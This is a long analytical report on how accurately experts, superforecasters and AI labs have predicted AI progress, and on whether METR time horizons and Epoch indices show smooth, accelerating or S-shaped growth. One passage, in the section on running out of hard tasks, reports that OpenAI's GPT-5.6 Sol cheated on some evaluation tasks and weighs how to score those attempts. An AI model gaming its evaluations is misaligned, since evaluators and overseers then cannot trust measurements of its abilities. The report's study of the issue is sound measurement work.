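The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually happened:

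| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look much better here, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have expected faster progress in their own fields, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

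Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A no-change rule would have failed on MATH.

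### Forecasts made in 2026

Several forecasters have still underestimated progress, despite having had years to learn from these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the institute published these answers in February 2026, it said that results since the survey closed suggested the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The institute's spring forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 were out of date before the survey had closed.

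On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on compute and later joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th percentile 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. She explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this slightly because recent progress might have been faster.

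By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

Her mistake was mainly in her choice of trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, METR's trend since 2023 gives about 42 hours at the end of 2026, and its trend since 2024 gives about 116. METR published those trends two weeks after she made her forecast. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in September would already be at her 80th percentile, and doubling every 3.6 months would take the horizon to about 85 hours by New Year. Both figures are third-hand, so how far off she was is still uncertain.

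### Radiologists, robotaxis and computer code

The most famous forecasts that set dates too early were about jobs and products. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if AI read scans perfectly, hospitals would still need someone to consult with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

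In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began charging for robotaxi rides in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car to monitor safety. The capability itself arrived closer to Musk's date. Waymo, a rival, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, though on a far smaller scale than he described.

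Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, the 90% prediction was false for the software industry as a whole. In October, Amodei said it was true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Critics objected that he had seemed to mean code in general. They also disputed how to count, since AI's share can be far higher when throwaway scripts are included than when only code in finished products is counted. His original statement did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure it, so both sides can still claim to be right.

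### How AI 2027 compares with reality

*AI 2027* offers a better test than these remarks because it made many specific predictions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A leading company was predicted to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October.

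The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories first, which gives between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The score for time horizons is 66% if reality is compared with the graph the authors published, which contained an error, or 104% if it is compared with what their model should have shown.

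In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% in its own forecasts. That doesn't necessarily mean reality was catching up with the scenario, because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. Their worst miss was on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

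Dividing the predicted time to a milestone by the relative pace of progress gives a new date. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding by about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but in the scenario progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

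The scenario also had AI progressing faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI coder was 2030, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028. He chose a later date than the model's because he suspected the model was missing something, and he now thinks his date looks more accurate. His personal forecast would therefore get a better grade than the scenario did.

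### Are forecasts of benchmarks too slow and forecasts of real-world use too fast?

The forecasting contests and the famous failed predictions suggest that people underestimate how well AI will score on tests and overestimate how quickly it will change ordinary life. But the two sets of forecasts came mostly from different people. Contestants on Hypermind had no obvious reason to talk up AI, while Musk and Amodei ran companies that would benefit if investors believed them. Comparing both kinds of forecast from the same people is fairer.

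The AI Digest survey allows this. Its 421 participants forecast five benchmarks as well as two measures of AI's place in the wider world, all for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
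| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

The benchmark forecasts were reasonably accurate, with some too high and others too low. The revenue forecast had the largest error, and it ran in the opposite direction to the supposed pattern. Epoch AI notes that the survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth many participants expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

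Unusual bullishness may have helped these participants forecast benchmarks well, but it can't be the whole explanation. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but those who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks about as well. By 2025, forecasters also had years of evidence on how quickly benchmark scores rise, which the Hypermind contestants lacked.

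Models of AI progress can also give dates that are too late, and one bad assumption was enough to make the forecast in Cotra's 2020 report much too late. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who says Cotra was roughly right about growth in spending and in computing power per dollar, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% multiplies it by 243.

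Cotra's other predictions for 2026 cover very different kinds of task. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, and had probably met her standard for playing a video game. It had also proved new theorems that she thought satisfied the spirit of her harder prediction about writing a paper for a top journal. But nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was clearly out of reach.

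Two of her predictions are close to the running example of making games by conversation. She thought AI could probably already make a basic visual novel, a story game with simple choices, from a one-paragraph request, but that it could not yet make an original text adventure with ten hours of good play.

Cotra estimates that AI reached her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her forecasts could still turn out to be well calibrated. She gave five milestones an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and another five a 20% chance, so if those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by then. Four had happened by mid-August, counted generously. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

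Forecasts may be better divided by how much has to change besides the AI than by whether they concern benchmarks or real-world use. A person can subscribe to a chatbot in a minute, so revenue can rise almost as soon as the product is good enough. A robotaxi company needs vehicles, permits and insurance in every city, and a wedding planner needs caterers to reply to emails. Similarly, tools that make simple 3D games from a prompt reached public trials well before there was much evidence of routine use.

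Famous failed forecasts are also a biased sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it was so confident and so wrong, but they would have forgotten a correct prediction in 2016 that radiologists would keep their jobs. The form of the claims adds to the bias, because a prediction that something will happen by 2020 can be wrong only by being too early. When AI does something nobody predicted, there is no failed prediction to remember. Contests that ask for a number can reveal errors in both directions.

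The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It's hard to say whether this is good, because the success rate depends on how bold the predictions were. A forecaster could get close to 100% by making only safe predictions.

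### Can AI make better forecasts?

AI systems now compete with human forecasters, though mostly on general questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and beat the bots, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

On the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates that lead to about a year of AI progress. The institute later announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would do on later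 questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. A live contest between superforecasters and AI systems on the same questions would settle the matter.

In February 2026 the institute reported that its median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on this benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of superforecasters' views, including how much such a result would mean. If the institute's later claim of parity holds up, the 2028 forecast may also prove too late.

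Many of the successful bots combine several forecasts, which also helped people in the 2022 tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 contest did this. None of these comparisons shows whether bots are better than experts at forecasting AI itself, or whether they can beat a simple trend line. The people in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat one even when they pooled their answers.

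## Has measured progress at the frontier been smooth?

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low mainly because she extrapolated from METR's trend since 2019, although time horizons had been growing faster since 2023. If progress had been perfectly smooth, starting the trend in 2019 or 2023 would have given her the same forecast. Researchers disagree about whether the pace rose once, is still rising or is about to fall, and many of them are interpreting the same few dozen measurements.

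### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well several kinds of curve predicted later results. It used the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and two indexes it built for the purpose. One index combined mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems to FrontierMath. The other used WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs and are scored on how accurately the programs classify data.

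Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure, t is years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and their own pace |
| Line with a possible break | One or two straight segments | Changes once at most, wherever the data suggest |
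| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, with p setting how quickly |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | Multiplies by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For METR's horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. The exponential curve means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

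A more flexible curve will usually pass closer to the points used to draw it, even if it is useless for forecasting, so Epoch tested its curves on later data. For METR's series, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the end of the series. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. It also dropped models one at a time to see whether the top-ranked curve changed.

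The pace of releases could have distorted the results, because a company that publishes many small updates can appear to improve faster than one that releases them together. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-setting models and filling in a value for every day between releases. Its main conclusions held in all four.

The reasoning split gave the best predictions for the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. In this report's terms, that is a jump followed by a trend break. A forecaster using the old pace would have expected a year of the new progress to take two to three years.

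The comparison is less informative about what happened after the break. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The pace may have risen once and stayed there, or it may still be rising. The split also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out. Epoch was comparing steady progress with accelerating progress and did not test for a ceiling. Two of the eight curves allow for a slowdown, but none levels off.

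### Easily checked tasks

Epoch uses "reasoning models" as shorthand for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers trained models to write out their reasoning, gave them more computing time for each answer, and made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a program can do the marking. A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer thousands of times, but it can't quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

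The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update gives this some support. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially. But the result on arguments only compares levels of ability, so models could be behind people there and still be catching up quickly.

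WeirdML complicates the explanation because a program can score it as easily as any other coding test, yet progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their training on such conditions. If so, automatic checking makes a speed-up possible, but developers also have to train for something close to the task. The WeirdML record may also be too short to show a break.

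Progress on 3D assets may be uneven. A program can check whether a mesh is closed, whether it stays under Roblox's triangle limit, and whether a character's elbow folds without crumpling. It is much harder to check automatically whether a chair looks like something a professional artist would put in a game. Text-to-3D systems may therefore get better at the repairs that untrained users can't do before they get better at design.

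### A second speed-up?

The ECI has kept rising since Epoch's study at about the pace that came with reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. The rate was about 18 points a year up to GPT-5 and 15 points a year afterwards. With only three models, that difference means little, but these scores show no sign that the public frontier has accelerated again.

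By contrast, METR's investigation of Anthropic found a recent speed-up in the company's own models, measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's added data from new, unreleased models.

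The unreleased models also affect whether this change looks like a jump or a trend break. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, the last model in METR's old series, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the internal models rule that out. As the invented 3D figures in the first section showed, a jump and a trend break can look identical for the first year, and Anthropic's speed-up is only about a year old.

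Anthropic's index could also rise faster without the whole field speeding up, because a company that starts behind its rivals can improve quickly by catching up. Counting unreleased models can also exaggerate a speed-up if the older models in the series are dated by their public release. Epoch's 2024 trend break is better established, because it appears on several measures and is based on models from many companies.

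### The case for an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so years of steady doubling can't rule out a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does. METR's researchers had considered an S-curve in 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed.

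They used METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

> h = γ × σ( δ₁ × d + δ₂ )

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and σ is the same S-shaped function, rising from 0 to 1, as in METR's success curves. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

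The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no influence on the fit. GPT-3.5's horizon is about 30 seconds, so a curve that put it at four and a half minutes would be nine times too high but would add only 16 to the sum of squared errors. A curve 20 minutes too low for GPT-5 would add 400. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, and its lower error is weak evidence about the doubling that came before them.

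Their second model gives a reason to expect levelling off. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it:

> h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base models and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, developers first made rapid progress with more data and bigger models. Scaling at that rate became too expensive, but reasoning arrived in time to keep overall progress going. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

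### How staggered S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues support the second model with a theorem about a simplified version. Suppose overall capability is the product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart, where α is at least 2:

> f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

They prove that f grows exponentially at first, keeps growing as the individual S-curves level off, and stays between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum after the last inflection point. With three technologies, for example, f is at first roughly proportional to e³ˣ, so it grows about 20-fold in each unit of time. Between the first and second inflection points, one technology has mostly levelled off and growth slows to about 7-fold. Growth slows to a little under 3-fold between the second and third, and nearly stops after the third. Measurements from only the first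 part would fit an exponential and give no sign of the ceiling.

But the theorem doesn't explain the speed-up that Epoch found. The growth rate of f can only fall, because the product loses one source of growth after another and never gains a new one. On a logarithmic graph, f bends downwards, whereas METR's horizons bent upwards after 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing until it arrives and then add a new source of growth. So a series of S-curves can speed up, as long as new technologies keep joining it.

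This makes the disagreement with Epoch smaller than it appears. Both groups split the record at reasoning models and credit those models with much of the recent growth, but Epoch fits a straight line to them while Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve.

### Testing the predicted ceiling

The single S-curve predicts a ceiling on the time horizon, which can be checked against later models. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve's value on 6 June should lie between them, which implies a ceiling of about 3 to 4.5 hours.

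METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so the ceiling must be converted before it can be compared with newer models' horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours in METR's revised results. Even if the curve had reached GPT-5's level by June 2025, the ceiling on the new tasks would be only about six hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval or caveat |
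|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Best model in METR's series to May 2026 | 2026 | 17.4 h | Above METR's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 h | Third-hand figure |

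The first two results in the table use the old tasks. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend. METR gave the figure for Opus 4.5 in a note dated 22 January, 18 days before the date on the S-curve preprint. That figure was already slightly above the old ceiling, but its interval was too wide to prove anything.

Opus 4.6's measured horizon was then twice the new ceiling. The bottom of its interval is still just below six hours, so that result alone doesn't quite refute the curve either. But the later models are further above the ceiling. The single S-curve could be right only if METR had overstated the best horizon of May 2026 almost threefold and Astra's more than sixfold. Errors that large are conceivable for one model but very unlikely for all of them, even allowing for errors they have in common because they were tested on the same tasks, so the single curve was wrong.

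The fitted version of the two-technology model is probably wrong as well. Extending METR's 207-day doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of roughly six hours in early July 2026, when the two-technology model was supposed to diverge from METR's trend. Reasoning had just passed its inflection point, so its contribution could at most double. If base models had nearly levelled off, the overall ceiling would be around 12 hours on the old tasks. GPT-5's horizon is three hours in METR's revised results, about 30% more than its 137 minutes on the old tasks, and the same adjustment raises the ceiling to about 16 hours. Astra's 40 hours would be well above that, though this test relies on a third-hand figure and several rough conversions.

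Ge and colleagues had cautioned that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. The 2026 ICML version, *Position*, replaces the preprint's question with a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, and it adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The ceiling predicted by the paper's own S-curve proved wrong, which is a good reason to want them.

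No measurement of past horizons could refute their more general claim that growth will stop unless researchers keep finding new advances, because whenever growth passes a predicted ceiling, a defender can add another S-curve for the technology responsible. To make the claim testable, somebody would have to say in advance what counts as a new advance and how far existing methods can go without one.

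### Guessing when a trend will end

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds that every exponential must end, but that we shouldn't assume it will end now. He compares the S-curve forecast to United Nations projections that kept predicting the fall in birth rates would slow, and to energy forecasts that kept predicting growth in solar power would level off. He prefers to estimate the limits directly, for example from how many data centres companies can build.

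For someone who can't do that, he suggests Lindy's Law, which says that a process of unknown type will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives it another seven years. Under one common version of the rule, if a trend has lasted T years, its chance of ending within the next s years is:

> s / (T + s)

With T = 7 and s = 2, this gives the 22% that Alexander quotes.

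The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch's results put such a change in late 2024. By November 2026 the new trend was about two years old, so the same formula gives it roughly a 50% chance of changing again within two years. The formula doesn't predict the direction of that change. Lindy's Law is a useful check on certainty that progress is about to stall, but it provides little assurance that the current pace will last until a particular milestone.

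### The same data with different futures

METR's record is too short and noisy to show which of many curves progress follows. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of AI models together. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The straight line gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for when AI could do tasks that would take a person 125 years, and the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032.

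Progress at the frontier is hard to measure partly because few tasks distinguish between the best models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR's original set had just 14 tasks. The models that produce the bend in the S-curve, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, are all in this range. A few unusually easy or hard tasks in it could have made progress appear to speed up or slow down.

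According to METR's January note, its error bars have historically covered about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Opus 4.5's true horizon could be three and a half hours or six and a half, according to the note, and there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last. If horizons double every 130.8 days, a factor of two is more than four months of progress, so a jump worth two or three months would be very hard to detect.

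Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in AI progress with Opus 4.6 could have been a statistical artefact. Many people thought AI was accelerating because the model's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The two ends of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 are about 16 months of progress apart.

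The timing of METR's measurements can also create apparent jumps. METR has limited staff, so it sometimes measures a model long after release or skips it. If it skips a model that accounted for half of the progress, the next model it measures appears to account for all of it.

### Running out of hard tasks

The intervals widened because the test was starting to run short of tasks that the models failed. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that a model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes most of those, researchers can put a lower limit on its ability but have little evidence for an upper one, so METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable.

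OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem in June 2026, because it cheated on some of the tasks. The result depends on what an evaluator does with those attempts. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

- counting the cheating as failure, which is METR's normal rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours
- leaving those attempts out: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
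- counting the cheating as success: more than 270 hours

At 130.8 days per doubling, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months. The lowest figure would make Sol no better than Opus 4.6 had been in February, which would suggest a lull, while the highest would suggest an enormous burst. METR's normal rule of counting cheating as failure is defensible, since a cheating model hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so a failure doesn't show that the task was beyond it. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming either success or failure, but it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

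METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it judged Sol's capabilities from benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This approach is sensible when assessing whether one model is dangerous, but using that judgment as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

The title of the November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update's much longer tasks should help with the shortage of tasks above 16 hours, but longer tasks are expensive to time. Nguyen and Fithian note that even in the January set, METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it lacked enough valid human attempts. They expect the method to be difficult to extend beyond tasks of about 30 hours.

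### When the ruler changes

Replacing a benchmark can also change the apparent pace of progress, even if the models stay the same. Costa examined this in an August 2026 audit of the public evidence for AI forecasts. He took seven models that METR had measured with both its original tasks and its January 2026 tasks, and fitted a line to the two sets of results:

> log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

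The slope would be 1 if the new tasks had made every horizon longer by the same factor. It is 1.206, so a doubling on the old tasks becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. A trend that doubled every 207 days on the old tasks would double about every 172 days on the new ones for the same AI models.

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the stretch could be negligible or almost twice as large as estimated. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, which they weren't. METR found that its new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but that is a weak test because the intervals are so wide, and many small differences in the same direction can still change the slope of a trend.

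However, a uniform stretch can't explain Epoch's result for METR's horizons. It would make the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models steeper by the same factor, so one would still be two to three times as steep as the other. Joining old results to new ones is riskier, because the change of test could be mistaken for a change in AI.

Costa found a similar problem with general knowledge tests, using six models that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores expressed as log odds, the slope between the two tests was 0.976, which suggests that MMLU-Pro is harder by a constant amount. The same scores gave a slope of 1.312 as percentages and 1.984 as logarithms of the percentages. Whether progress appears steady across the two tests therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

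### Too few independent measurements

If horizons rose smoothly with computing power, a sudden increase could simply mean that a company had paid for a much bigger training run. Researchers would like to check this, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 systems whose developers publish the model itself for others to run had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them. For the 27 closed systems, the problem was mainly secrecy, with compute estimates missing for 19, including every one released in 2026.

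METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks suit reasoning models unusually well, all 52 results share the same bias, and adding METR's result for another model won't reveal it. Costa chose his systems for a particular analysis, so the 73% applies only to his sample. He also had no access to companies' internal results, which may be far more complete.

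Two findings make this dependence less worrying. Epoch's ECI and mathematics index combine many other benchmarks, and both show the 2024 break. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from METR's results without converting it back into human working time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The steady rise in METR's chart therefore doesn't seem to be a side effect of how METR converts ability into hours, although both calculations use the same tasks.

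Evidence about changes since 2025 would be more convincing if evaluators ran many of the same models on both old and new tests. Costa estimates that METR would need to run about 31 models on both to reliably detect a 10% stretch in its scale. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer publicly available.

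## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden new ability?

Even if AI ability rose in a straight line, what people can do with it could still change abruptly. Mistakes compound in long tasks, pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show progress below the pass mark, and many benchmarks consist of tasks that are about equally hard.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an AI builds a small game in 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the game. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a working game is p²⁰.

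| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

An improvement from 90% to 99% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it separates a tool that nearly always fails from one that usually works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for the last column, where s is the required success rate:

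> number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. Single-step scores can therefore seem to stall while task length grows exponentially. A model needs 93.3% accuracy per step to complete a 10-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 20, 40 and 80 steps at the same success rate, it needs 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%. Each doubling in length requires about half the percentage-point gain of the one before.

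Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. A model gets a list of words, each with a number attached, and has to keep a running total as words come up one at a time. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would still have been at 86% after 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell during the task, partly because models made more new mistakes when their input included their earlier ones.

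Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one go without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. This gap shows that per-step reliability can improve suddenly when developers change how a model works. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and it also ignores a model's ability to notice and fix mistakes.

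### Pass marks and tasks of similar difficulty

Suppose professional artists score generated 3D objects out of 100 and accept anything above 70. One system's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and its average starts at 55 and rises by five points a year. Over five years, the share of objects the artists accept rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Quality improves by the same amount every year, but more than two-thirds of the increase in acceptance happens in the two years when the average rises from 65 to 75. Someone who can't fix flaws in a 3D object needs a higher pass mark than a trained artist does, so the tool would seem to become useful later for that person, but just as suddenly.

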